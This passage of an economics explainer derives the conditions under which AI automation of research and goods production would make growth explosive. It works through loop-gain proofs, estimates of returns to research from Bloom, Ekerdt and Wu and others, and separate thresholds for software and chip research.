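Now suppose that capital keeps pace with output, so that K is proportional to Y. Since Y is proportional to A·K^α, K is too, which rearranges to

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting this into the idea equation leaves only A:

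growth of A ∝ A^ε, where ε = λ·f_A/(1−α) − β.

As before, growth explodes if ε is positive, stays constant if ε is zero and fades if ε is negative. Taking β outside gives ε = β·(G − 1), where G = f_A·r/(1−α). If machines also take over a share f_Y of the human tasks in goods production, labour's weight there falls to (1−α)(1−f_Y), so

G = f_A·r / [(1−α)(1−f_Y)].

The formula gives the effect of a 1% rise in A after one pass through the loop. Capital rises by 1% divided by labour's weight in goods, research input rises by f_A times that amount, and A rises by r times the increase in research input. If this new rise in A is more than 1%, the next round is bigger than the last.

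The table shows how large r must be for G to exceed 1 when the labour share is 0.6 before any further automation.

| Further automation of goods (f_Y) | f_A = 25% | f_A = 50% | f_A = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The 0.6 in the top right corner is also the limit for an economy that buys research with goods. All these figures assume that σ is 1. If σ is well below 1, the remaining human tasks become what Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", and capital's weight doesn't stay fixed as machines multiply.

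### The proof

Trammell and Korinek use this derivation to explain the condition, but they refer readers elsewhere for a proof. A proof is needed because capital can't keep pace with output during an explosion. Capital grows at the rate i·Y/K − δ, where i is the share of output that the economy invests and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If K were always proportional to Y, this rate would never change. For capital to grow by 100% or 1,000% a year, output has to become much larger relative to capital. This lag in capital weakens the loop, and a proof has to show whether the effect is large enough to prevent the explosion.

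Ignore wear and tear for the moment. The trick is to replace K by k = K^(1−α) and A by a = A^β. Extra capital is proportional to A·K^α, and differentiating k multiplies this by K^(−α), so K cancels and the rise in k depends only on A. A cancels from the rise in a in the same way. Apart from constants, the two equations become

dk/dt = a^n, with n = 1/β

da/dt = k^m, with m = λ·f_A/(1−α).

Multiplying m by n gives G. (With further automation of goods, (1−α)(1−f_Y) takes the place of 1−α throughout.)

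Dividing the second equation by the first gives a^n da = k^m dk. Integrating both sides shows that a^(n+1) and k^(m+1) rise in proportion, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point and stops mattering as both grow. This makes k roughly a power of a, so from some date onwards

da/dt ≥ C·a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1),

where C is a positive constant.

If a rises at exactly this minimum speed, each doubling of a takes 2^(1−η) times as long as the one before. When η is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When η is 1 or less, the doubling times don't shrink, and a matching upper limit on da/dt rules out an explosion. η is above 1 when m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to m·n > 1, the same condition as G > 1.

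For example, if λ = 1, β = 1, the labour share is 0.6 and machines do 90% of research, then G is 1.5 and η is 1.2. Each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the last, and A becomes infinite after about 7.7 times the first doubling time. If capital kept pace with output, each doubling would take 29% less time, and A would become infinite after only 3.4 times the first doubling time. So the short derivation gives the right threshold but can exaggerate the acceleration. The exaggeration is small while growth is slow compared with depreciation, because capital then stays close to a fixed multiple of output, but it increases as growth speeds up.

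Wear and tear does not move the threshold. If 5% of machines wear out each year, capital growth is always 5 percentage points lower, which cuts 7% growth to 2% but 200% growth only to 195%. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives the mathematical version: the loss is proportional to k, and when G is above 1 the gain eventually rises faster than k. Wear and tear can delay the explosion, but it cannot destroy the capital stock first as long as people have some weight in making goods, because machines become more productive as they become scarce.

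### An error in the original proof

The condition for partly automated economies comes from Aghion and colleagues, who write it as

σ·β > (1−α)(1−φ).

Two of these symbols have other meanings here. Their σ is not the elasticity of substitution, and their β is not the diminishing-returns parameter.

| Quantity | In Aghion and colleagues | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in A, with other inputs fixed | σ | 1 |
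| Labour's weight in goods production | 1−α | (1−α)(1−f_Y) |
| Exponent on capital in the idea equation | β | λ·f_A |
| How much harder ideas become to find as A rises | 1−φ | β |

With these replacements, their condition becomes λ·f_A > (1−α)(1−f_Y)·β, which is G > 1.

In the worked example, α, β and φ are all one half, so the condition reduces to σ > 1/2. Machines have half the weight in goods production and do half the research. These halves cancel in G, so G equals r, provided that λ is 1 and r measures the effect on total productivity (here, A raised to the power σ). Explosive growth therefore requires r > 1. The example shows that a singularity doesn't require full automation, but it does require ideas that are fairly easy to find.

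The condition was correct, but the published proof contained a mistake. Aghion and colleagues multiplied the growth rates of A and K and tried to turn the product into an inequality in A alone. This works when machines do all the research, people make the goods and λ is 1, because K then cancels. In the general case K does not cancel, and the final step of their argument fails. Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof.

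Jones, one of the chapter's three authors, suspected that a simpler proof existed and thought finding one would be a good test for AI models. On 13 December 2025 he gave the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced the short argument with k and a. The version above differs in one step, where it divides the two equations instead of differentiating one of them a second time, as ChatGPT did. Both methods give the same inequality.

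### Fully automating one sector

Aghion and colleagues give four examples of growth explosions, and partial automation is the third. The first two each automate one sector completely.

Start with research. Suppose machines do all of it while people make goods without machines, so that Y = A·L. Capital then rises only in proportion to A, and the idea equation becomes

growth of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

Growth explodes if λ is greater than β, so r must be above 1. Trammell and Korinek reach the same condition for a more realistic economy in which machines help make goods but can't make up for a shortage of workers. Once such an economy has plenty of machines, adding more increases output by almost nothing, so capital no longer amplifies a rise in A.

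Fully automated research therefore leads to explosive growth only if r is above 0.6 when machines can substitute for workers in producing goods (σ = 1), or above 1 when they can't. But if A multiplies labour alone, and so already includes capital's amplifying effect, r is 1/0.6 times as large. The threshold is then 1 even when σ = 1, because using 0.6 would count the amplification twice.

Automating goods production has a much more dramatic effect. If machines do all the work, Y = A·K, and capital grows at a rate proportional to A. In the first of the four examples, A improves for reasons outside the model, so growth accelerates but is finite at every date. The outcome changes if research uses machines as well. Labour's weight in goods is now zero, so the formula for G divides by zero, but a version of the earlier proof still works. Dividing the idea equation by the capital equation and integrating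 shows that, in the long run,

A ∝ K^(λ·f_A/(1+β)).

Capital grows at a rate proportional to A, so its growth rate is a positive power of K. Growth therefore explodes for any positive r and any positive f_A, however quickly ideas become harder to find. The only condition is that machines can produce enough to replace themselves as they wear out. Only machines make goods, so if they can't replace themselves, their stock shrinks, and so does the research that depends on it.

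An explosion that is certain in the model may still be very slow. With λ = 1, β = 3 and fully automated research, the exponent is one quarter, so capital's growth rate doubles each time the capital stock rises 16-fold. If capital starts out growing at 10% a year and wear and tear is negligible, the singularity is 40 years away. If machines do only a tenth of research, the exponent is 0.025. Capital must then rise about a trillion-fold for its growth rate to double, and the singularity is 400 years away. Capital would be growing by only about 13% a year after one century and 20% after two.

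The fourth example begins with AI that improves itself. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each with its own productivity, and let cognitive productivity follow the equation dA/dt = A^(1+ε) with a positive ε. Machine intelligence then becomes infinite at a finite date without any contribution from capital. Output does not necessarily become infinite too, because production also requires physical tasks, which they consider uncontroversial. Output explodes only if the infinitely capable AI also keeps improving physical productivity, and a natural limit on that productivity would prevent the explosion.

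### The argument from full automation

If AI can do everything workers do, it affects both sectors at once. Davidson asks what would happen if Google announced robots that could do any human job more cheaply than a person. Total labour would then be people plus robots, and the economy could invest in more robots. Labour would rise with output again, as it did before the demographic transition. More ideas would lead to more output, more output to more robots, and more robots to more ideas.

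Davidson reaches the same conclusion by treating AI as capital. If a country keeps handing out laptops, output rises at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones. AI systems could replace both the laptop and its user, so returns to further investment need not fall.

The argument rests on the increasing returns that nonrival ideas create. Once robots can replace workers, all the inputs behind those returns can accumulate, and growth becomes explosive unless new technology becomes extremely hard to find. After accounting for objections such as bottlenecks, Davidson gives more than a one-in-three chance that the robots would raise world growth above 30% a year.

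Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on the argument. They write output as Y = A·K^d, where K includes the AI systems that replace workers, and assume that research takes a fixed share of output. If copying every factory and machine doubled output, d would be 1. But a fixed supply of land or some other input could make d smaller. They find that growth explodes when

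r + d > 1.

The conditions G > 1 and r + d > 1 are the same threshold, because the inputs that can't accumulate have a weight of 1−d, so G = r/(1−d).

Erdil and Besiroglu's proof differs from ChatGPT's. Output growth is the sum of a contribution from new ideas and a contribution from new capital. A weighted average of two positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean with the same weights. Erdil and Besiroglu choose the weights so that A cancels from the geometric mean, which leaves the growth rate of output at least as large as a constant times a power of Y. The exponent is positive when r + d is above 1. In an earlier step, they allow any production function with increasing returns and treat ideas as one more input that must rise in proportion to the rest. They can then guarantee an explosion only for r above one half. The lower threshold depends on A multiplying everything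 else in the economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu set r to 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, so d has to be above 0.68. But Bloom and colleagues measure research input in people, while research in Erdil and Besiroglu's model uses goods. Measuring the input in goods gives a smaller r for the same history. With a labour share of 0.6 and a constant share of the population in research, r falls from 0.32 to about 0.21, which raises the minimum d to 0.79. The argument still holds with this correction if d is close to 1.

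Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that output could grow by 30% a year without any new ideas, because the economy could build AI workers quickly. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow by 30% a year. They count this as explosive growth, as Davidson would, but it is growth at a constant rate with no singularity. This growth rate depends on the cost of a machine worker, not on r. After considering objections, they judge 30% growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work.

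### The knife-edge objection

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, responds to both reports. It accepts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but calls the explosive forecasts "a trivial consequence" of the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. That model gives steady growth only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. Growth fades if the exponent is slightly lower and accelerates without limit if it is slightly higher. The essay also argues that both reports underestimate diminishing returns to research.

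The first criticism is correct if A never changes. But if research raises A, growth can explode even when d is below 1. With r = 0.32, growth explodes at d = 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7, and at d = 0.9 the loop gain is 3.2. An error of a few percentage points in d would not change the conclusion.

Davidson's report applies the knife-edge argument to steady growth instead. In most models where growth comes from within the economy, steady growth requires a parameter to take one exact value. Davidson cites a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that this holds for a wide class of models. The best-supported exception relies on steady population growth, which the United Nations does not expect to last through this century.

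On diminishing returns, the essay cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that US research productivity halves every 13 years. But their estimate of r, 0.32, already includes this decline, because r measures what extra research achieves as ideas become harder to find. If ideas did not become harder to find, β would be zero and r infinite. When machines do all the work and nothing else is scarce, even an r of 0.05 is enough for explosive growth.

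The essay's better point is its prediction that r will fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. The proofs treat λ and β as constants, and nobody has observed β at levels of technology far beyond today's. If β keeps rising with A, r keeps falling, and G eventually drops below 1 if some input remains scarce. Growth would then accelerate for a time and later slow down. Trammell and Korinek note that this must happen if there is a finite pool of technologies to discover. The slowdown would rule out infinite output, which nobody expects, but growth could still pass 30% a year first.

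The essay also cites Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers has driven down what each extra worker adds, and argues that the same would happen with AI workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, however, the economy builds factories and equipment along with AI workers, so returns fall only because of inputs it can't build. To prevent an explosion at r = 0.32, those inputs would need a combined weight of about a third. Trammell and Korinek put the weight of natural resources below 5%.

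### Exactly at the threshold

If G is exactly 1 and the population is constant, the economy grows at a constant rate, as in Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model. If the population rises, growth accelerates, though its rate is finite at every date. The effect of A on its own growth rate still cancels out, but a larger population supplies more workers and researchers, so A's growth rate is proportional to L^λ. If the population rises by 1% a year and λ is 1, the growth rate itself rises by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years, or more slowly if capital lags behind output.

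| Loop gain | Constant population | Growing population |
|---|---|---|
| G below 1 | Growth fades towards zero | Balanced growth |
| G equal to 1 | Balanced growth | Accelerating growth |
| G above 1 | Explosive growth | Explosive growth, at an earlier date |

These categories describe the distant future, and the differences between them can be tiny over a century. Suppose β is 1, the population is constant, capital keeps pace with output and A grows by 2% today. At G = 1.01, the growth rate reaches 2.04% after a hundred years, and the singularity is 5,000 years away. At G = 0.99, the growth rate falls to 1.96% after a hundred years and to 1% after 5,000. Growth would therefore barely change as an economy slowly automated its way past the threshold. How much growth accelerates over decades depends on how far G rises above 1 and how large β is.

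Market forces might also keep growth steady. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, research has increasing returns that would normally make growth explode, but they also attract new firms. The firms divide the research effort among more products, and growth settles at a constant rate. Davidson takes the idea seriously but doubts the model, partly because it predicts that the number of firms will grow faster than the population and that a ban on new products would send output to infinity. The model's steady growth may also depend on firms' fixed costs rising in exact proportion to their technology. Peretto told Davidson that growth would not settle at a constant rate if these costs rose with the 0.9th power of technology instead.

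## Estimated returns to research and the distance to the threshold

Whether fully automated research would make growth explode depends mostly on r. With a labour share of 0.6 and σ equal to 1, the threshold for r is 0.6. Nobody can measure r by experiment, since that would require increasing research in one of two identical countries for decades and comparing the two. Economists instead infer r from how much research past growth has required.

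### Inferring r from past growth

In balanced growth, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research input. If research input grows by 4% a year for decades while A grows by 1%, r is one quarter.

Bloom and colleagues apply this reasoning to the United States from the 1930s to 2014. They measure A by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. To measure research input, they take national spending on intellectual property (mostly R&D, but also software, films, music and books) and divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Research input rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by almost half. TFP growth per unit of research input therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year.

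Growth slowed, so the economy was not quite in balanced growth, and the estimate has to allow for that. If λ is 1, the growth produced by each unit of research is A^(−β), which falls by β% whenever A rises by 1%. Bloom and colleagues' published β of 3.1 matches a 5.1% yearly fall in research productivity if A grew by about 1.65% a year. The returns to research are then 1/3.1, or 0.32. Dividing 1.65% by the 4.3% yearly growth in research input would give 0.38, because that calculation ignores the slowdown.

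The estimate of r depends on the period. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell only 1.7-fold, about half the average yearly pace, so those decades alone would probably give a higher r. The estimate also depends on crediting all TFP growth to US research. Some of that growth came from moving workers and capital to better uses, and leaving it out would lower r. American firms also use ideas from abroad, and foreign research may have grown faster or slower than American research. Bloom and colleagues point out that such changes would not overturn their main finding that research productivity fell sharply, but the changes could still move r by enough to matter for the distance to the threshold.

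Some economists think the aggregate figures exaggerate how much harder ideas have become to find. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product has as many researchers as before and may improve just as fast, yet research productivity for the whole economy appears to halve. Bloom and colleagues therefore also measured research productivity within narrow fields. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled.

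*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites two studies that disagree about β. Ang and Madsen used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and adjusted research effort for the growing variety of products. Their estimates imply a β of about 0.02. Klüppel and Knott put β slightly below zero and suspect that firms have become worse at managing research. A β of 0.02 would make r enormous and the threshold easy to pass, unless λ is also close to zero. A β below zero would make growth explode even with a fixed number of researchers, so something else would have to be keeping US growth flat or falling.

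### Falling ability among researchers

Counting researchers overstates the growth of research input if newer researchers are less able on average. Suppose the number of researchers doubles while their average ability falls by a quarter. Effective research input then rises by only half, so the same growth in A implies higher returns. Dividing spending by average pay does not correct this, because pay also reflects ability.

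Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate how far the average ability of researchers has fallen in the United States. The share of workers doing research has tripled since 1960 because far more people went to college, even though the share of graduates who become researchers has fallen. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the fall in ability to the growth in college attendance. Graduates' choices between research and other work have slightly offset the fall.

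They infer ability from earnings. Pay has become more unequal among both researchers and other graduates, as would happen if colleges had admitted people with a wider range of ability. In a survey that followed graduates from 2010 to 2015, those who left research had earned about 5% less than those who stayed, after adjusting for sex and ethnicity. Those who moved into research had earned about 13% more than the graduates who stayed in other work. People near the margin between research and other work therefore seem less able than the average researcher.

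In Ekerdt and Wu's model, the average ability of researchers fell 49% between 1960 and 2017. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the data to 2021 and estimate a fall of 52.6%. They regard this decline as temporary because it stops once the share of workers in research stops rising. Only the rest of the decline in research productivity, which comes from ideas getting harder to find, limits growth in the long run.

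Separating the two makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which adds about half a percentage point a year to income growth. Predicted growth is proportional to r, so r rises from 0.32 to 0.59. That is almost exactly the threshold, so small revisions matter. The paper's current abstract gives no multiple and says only that the correction can lead to "substantial upward revisions".

The weakest step is probably inferring unequal ability from unequal pay. If employers started paying more for the same differences in ability, earnings would spread out without any change in who does research. The estimated fall in ability is sensitive to this. According to the appendix, it would be about 8 percentage points smaller if the rise in inequality had been 10% smaller in both groups.

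Patents provide some independent support. Inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, in a comparison of patents from the same year that counts only the first ten years of each career. Test scores of young scientists and engineers also fell between two generations, while those of other workers did not. But later inventors may need longer to learn what is already known, as Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge. In that case, part of the decline they call temporary would belong in β.

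### The distance in tasks

The table shows the automated share of work above which growth explodes under each estimate, assuming a labour share of 0.6 before further automation. As before, the automated shares count only work that people were still doing when the model begins, weighted by cost.

| | r = 0.32 (Bloom and colleagues) | r = 0.6 (Ekerdt and Wu) |
|---|---|---|
| Loop gain if machines do all research and no more of goods production | 0.53 | 1 |
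| Share of goods tasks needed if machines do all research | 47% | 0% |
| Share of goods tasks needed if machines do half of research | 73% | 50% |
| Share needed if it is the same in goods and research | 65% | 50% |

At r = 0.32, fully automating research would not cause explosive growth unless machines also took over nearly half of the work that people do in producing goods and services. At r = 0.6, fully automating research would put the economy exactly on the threshold, and any further automation of goods production would push it past that point.

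An economy below the threshold can still speed up a great deal for a time. At r = 0.32, a permanent tenfold increase in research input eventually doubles A and, once capital catches up, makes output per head about 3.4 times as high. Such an increase is conceivable. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, and the world has about the same number of human researchers. The stock of these chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years, and at that pace it would grow tenfold in under three years.

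Trammell and Korinek use a higher threshold than the table does for explosive growth from automating research alone. They set the threshold for r at 1, because they assume that extra machines can't make up for a shortage of workers in producing goods. By this test, r = 0.32 is less than a third of the required value, and r = 0.6, which is at the table's threshold, is 40% too low.

Part of this difference comes from how economists measure A. In the model behind the stricter test, A is output per worker, which has grown faster than TFP because it includes capital's amplifying effect. With a labour share of 0.6, an r of 0.32 based on TFP becomes 0.53 when A is output per worker, and 0.6 becomes 1. With a threshold of 1, these figures put the economy in the same position relative to the threshold as the table does. The stricter test's conclusion is right only if extra capital would add much less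 to output during an acceleration than it has in the past.

The estimate of r also depends on how research input is measured. If past research used equipment as heavily as the rest of the economy, the same history gives an r of about 0.265 instead of 0.32. Fully automated research would then have a loop gain of 0.44, and machines would also have to take over about 56% of goods tasks to reach the threshold. In the lab-equipment model, r is lower still, at 0.21, because the model also assumes that general productivity makes laboratories more effective.

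### What the ratio leaves open

The historical data constrain the ratio r = λ/β much more tightly than either parameter alone. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, but dividing both λ and β by ten would leave r unchanged. The two cases below assume that research and goods production are automated far enough for the loop gain to reach 1.5, and that A is growing by 2% a year. They have the same threshold but very different consequences. The last row assumes that capital keeps pace with output, which makes both dates too early.

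| | λ = 1, β = 3.1 | λ = 0.1, β = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Immediate effect of ten times as much research on the flow of ideas | 10 times | 1.26 times |
| Time until the singularity | 32 years | 320 years |

In the extreme case, both parameters are close to zero. More research then barely affects growth, which would also explain why growth stayed roughly constant as the number of researchers rose. Trammell and Korinek describe a version in which the growth rate has a fixed ceiling, for example because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Automating research would bring growth closer to the ceiling, but growth would not explode unless better technology also raised the ceiling, a possibility they regard as speculative for now.

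### Whether human returns apply to machines

Both estimates of r describe research by people. Ekerdt and Wu's correction bears most directly on machines. A laboratory can run more copies of its best AI model without having to accept less able researchers, so Trammell and Korinek suggest that the higher estimate may be the relevant one. But copies of a single model may think alike and so duplicate one another's work more than people do.

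Trammell and Korinek also argue that λ might be higher for machines than for people. People think in separate brains and exchange information slowly, and adding researchers just adds more separate brains. Extra computing power can instead go into a larger, better connected system. They compare ignoring this possibility to judging the benefits of a bigger population on the assumption that everyone has to live on their own farm, with no laboratories or cities.

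The benefit of reducing duplication depends on the value of λ for people. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.56, machines that avoided all duplication would have a λ of 1 and an r of 0.64, which is past the threshold. If people already have a λ of 1, reducing duplication can't help. Machines would then need a λ of nearly 1.9 to reach the threshold at the estimated β of 3.1, which means that doubling research would have to increase the flow of ideas more than 3.6-fold. Trammell and Korinek think increasing returns of this kind are possible, but they give no estimate.

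β might also be lower for machines. If new ideas are combinations of old ones, ideas may get harder to find partly because no human mind can survey the growing number of combinations. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Agrawal and colleagues in which large AI models face less of this difficulty. Machines might also avoid the years of study that each new generation of scientists needs.

Machines would also find the easiest ideas first, so a lower β is plausible only to the extent that human limitations cause the growing difficulty of research. With λ at 1, β would have to fall from 3.1 to below 1.67 for fully automated research to cause an explosion. Human limitations would have to account for at least 46% of the growing difficulty, even if machines removed all of that part. The growth data can't show how much of the difficulty comes from human limitations, because they reduce research productivity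 in the same way as running out of easy ideas.

Research by machines could also have lower returns than research by people. Almeida and colleagues suggest that AI could make duplication worse, produce unreliable results and give human researchers more to check. Trammell and Korinek add that research may depend on information available only from practical experience in the wider economy, in which case even a large number of brilliant virtual researchers would have to wait for it.

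### A model in which explosions are rare

Almeida and colleagues conclude that an explosion would need "very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values". Their most informative model has two kinds of knowledge, general knowledge A and knowledge about AI, which can be called B. Each makes researchers in the other field more productive:

growth of A = (B · R1)^0.8 / A^3.1

growth of B = (A · R2)^0.8 / B^0.4

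R1 and R2 are the numbers of human researchers in the two fields. Bloom and colleagues estimated the exponents of 3.1 for the US economy and 0.4 for the semiconductor industry, while 0.8 is an assumption.

The two kinds of knowledge reinforce each other, but too weakly to produce explosive growth. A 1% rise in B eventually raises A by 0.8/3.1, or 0.26%, and a 1% rise in A raises B by 0.8/0.4, or 2%. A 1% rise in either one therefore feeds back as a further rise of only 0.52%, so growth settles at a constant rate. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, A grows by 1.6% and B by 5.2%. If the number shrinks by 1% a year, growth would fade towards zero. Almeida and colleagues report the same rates with minus signs for this case, but neither kind of knowledge can shrink in these equations.

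In their simulations of this model, growth explodes only when the exponent 0.4 becomes negative, meaning that AI knowledge makes further AI discoveries easier. But the model itself only requires an exponent below 0.21, and Trammell and Korinek's reading of the same semiconductor evidence implies about 0.2.

In another of their models, AI makes existing knowledge easier to use, and growth is briefly very fast before it settles down. In a third, AI raises λ, so growth speeds up without limit if the population grows and collapses if the population shrinks.

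The cautious conclusion depends most on the assumption, made in all three models, that people do the research. The number of researchers follows the population. AI makes them more productive but never replaces them, and higher output doesn't fund more of them, so the models have no feedback loop from output to research. Almeida and colleagues made this assumption deliberately because, when they wrote in January 2024, they regarded AI that could replace researchers as science fiction.

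Restoring the missing feedback from output to the number of machine researchers reverses their result without changing any of their estimates. If machines do all the research in both fields, and their number rises in proportion to output, which in turn rises in proportion to A, then every 1% rise in A brings 1% more machines. In general research, this offsets some of the growing difficulty and reduces the exponent on A from 3.1 to 2.3. In AI research, a higher A makes each researcher more productive and also funds more of them, so the exponent doubles from 0.8 to 1.6.

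A 1% rise in B now raises A by 0.8/2.3, or 0.35%, and a 1% rise in A raises B by 1.6/0.4, or 4%. A 1% rise in either becomes a 1.39% rise after one full loop, so growth is explosive. If people keep some of the tasks and σ is 1, growth becomes explosive once machines do more than about 63% of the research in both fields.

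## Separate thresholds for software, chips and the rest of research

At Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.32, growth explodes only once machines have taken over 65% of human work in both research and goods production. In that calculation, a richer economy can build more machines but not better ones. But AI systems improve as new chips do more calculations than the ones they replace and better software gets more work out of the same chip. When Davidson and colleagues add both kinds of progress to the model, the threshold falls from 65% to 13%.

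### AI labour as chips times software

In their model, AI labour is the product of three quantities:

M = Q · H · S

Q is the number of chips, H is the quality of each chip (calculations per chip), and S is the quality of the software (useful AI work per calculation). Doubling any of the three doubles AI labour. The economy buys chips with its output, so Q eventually rises in proportion to output, while H and S rise only through research.

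Software, chip quality and general productivity A each have the usual idea production function, with their own λ and β. Each therefore has its own returns to research: r_S for software, r_H for chips (H for hardware) and r_A for everything else. People and AI systems both do research in every field. A 1% rise in AI labour raises research input by f_S% in software, f_H% in chip design and f_A% in general research.

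### How two fields can offset each other's diminishing returns

An example with two technologies is enough to show what the extra research sectors change. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, machines do all the research on software and chips, and λ is 1 in both fields. Let r_S = 0.5 and r_H = 0.6, both invented values.

If only software could improve, progress would fade, because a 1% gain in software provides 1% more AI labour, which eventually adds only another 0.5% to software. Progress would also fade if only chips could improve, because each 1% gain would lead to only another 0.6%. When both can improve, a 1% rise in AI labour raises software by 0.5% and chip quality by 0.6%. AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it rises by a further 1.1%. Since this is more than the initial 1%, growth explodes.

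Better chips keep providing software research with more AI labour, and better software does the same for chip research. This allows both fields to overcome their diminishing returns, even though ideas are no easier to find in either.

Adding the two percentages works here because both fields use the same pool of AI labour. In a more general network of technologies, progress in one field may help some fields a great deal and others not at all. The general condition therefore uses a matrix, a table showing how much the yearly addition to each stock rises when one of the stocks rises by 1%. In the example, β is 2 for software and 1.67 for chips, which gives these entries:

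| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to software | 0% | 1% |
| Yearly addition to chip quality | 1% | 0.33% |

Suppose software is growing by 10% a year and chip quality by 11.8%. According to the table, the yearly additions to software grow by 11.8%, and the yearly additions to chip quality grow by 10% plus a third of 11.8%, or 13.9%. In both fields, the additions grow 1.18 times as fast as the stock, so the stock's growth rate rises.

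Mathematicians call the number 1.18 the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. If E is the matrix and ρ(E) its dominant eigenvalue, growth is explosive when

ρ(E) > 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the condition in this form. Inputs that the economy buys and accumulates, such as chips, have their own rows and columns, so the matrix captures both the feedback from output to research and how advances in one field help research in others. With a single technology, the matrix has one entry, 1+ε, and the condition reduces to the familiar ε > 0.

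### The condition for AI

The eigenvalue condition reduces to a sum when all the feedback runs through AI labour. The table shows how much additional AI labour a 1% rise in AI labour produces through each of its uses. The last column uses Davidson and colleagues' values, roughly 1 for r_S, 5 for r_H, 0.32 for r_A and 0.6 for the labour share.

| Where the extra AI labour works | What it raises | Further rise in AI labour (%) | With their values |
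|---|---|---|---|
| Goods production | Output, and so the number of chips | f_Y | f_Y |
| Software research | Software quality | f_S·r_S | f_S |
| Chip research | Chip quality | f_H·r_H | 5f_H |
| General research | Productivity, then output and the number of chips | f_A·r_A/(1−α) | 0.53f_A |

The labour share cancels in the first row. Extra AI labour raises output by (1−α)·f_Y%, and the investment that follows multiplies this by 1/(1−α).

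Growth explodes if the four effects add up to more than 1%:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

or roughly

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1.

If nobody automates software or chip research, only the first and last terms remain, and the condition rearranges to G > 1, the condition for a single research sector. The thresholds are calculated by division.

| Where machines take over human tasks | Sum | Share needed for explosive growth |
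|---|---|---|
| The same share everywhere | 7.53f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | About 100% |
| The same share everywhere, without the chip term | 2.53f | 40% |

Improving software accounts for the fall from 65% to 40%, and improving chips accounts for the further fall to 13%. General research doesn't appear on its own in the table because its term reaches only 0.53 even with full automation.

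The sum also explains why Davidson and colleagues' simulated economy reaches a singularity once all software research and only 5% of everything else are automated. Automating software research alone brings the sum to 1. Automating 5% of everything else adds about 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from chip research.

These thresholds are for an explosion in AI labour. Output also explodes only if AI labour does some of the work in goods production or general research. If machines took over 30% of chip research and nothing else, chips would improve explosively but would be used only to design better chips, so nobody outside the chip industry would be richer. Even a small automated share in goods production would eventually make output explode too, though perhaps only once chips had improved enormously.

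All the thresholds also assume that σ is 1 and that the economy can keep making more chips as its output grows.

### Where the chip estimate comes from

Chip research supplies about two thirds of the sum when automation is uniform, so the 13% threshold depends mainly on r_H. Its value of 5 comes from Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, a ratio of 5. The same kind of calculation gives returns about a sixteenth as high for the economy as a whole.

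This credits chip research with all the growth in density. But chipmakers also depend on lenses, chemicals, precision machinery and design software, and some of the research behind these takes place in other industries. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) lists such spillovers among the main obstacles to measuring research input. Bloom and colleagues, who collected the chip data, knew of the problem and left out the falling price of light because they couldn't add up all the research behind electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They kept chips, one of the cases they were most confident in.

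A made-up example shows how spillovers would change the threshold. Suppose half of the research behind chip progress took place in supplying industries, where research effort grew by only 3% a year. Total effort then grew by 5% a year, not 7%, so the returns to all of this research are 7. Chip research itself accounts for half of that, or 3.5, so the threshold for automating chip research alone rises from 20% to 29%. If machines also take over the same share of research in the supplying industries, the threshold falls to 14%. Spillovers therefore weaken the case that automating a few chip companies would be enough, but not the case that broad automation would be enough.

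The existing data are also consistent with a lower r_H. Almeida and colleagues used a β of 0.4 for semiconductors, which implies an r_H of 2.5 if λ is 1. That would raise the uniform threshold from 13% to 20%.

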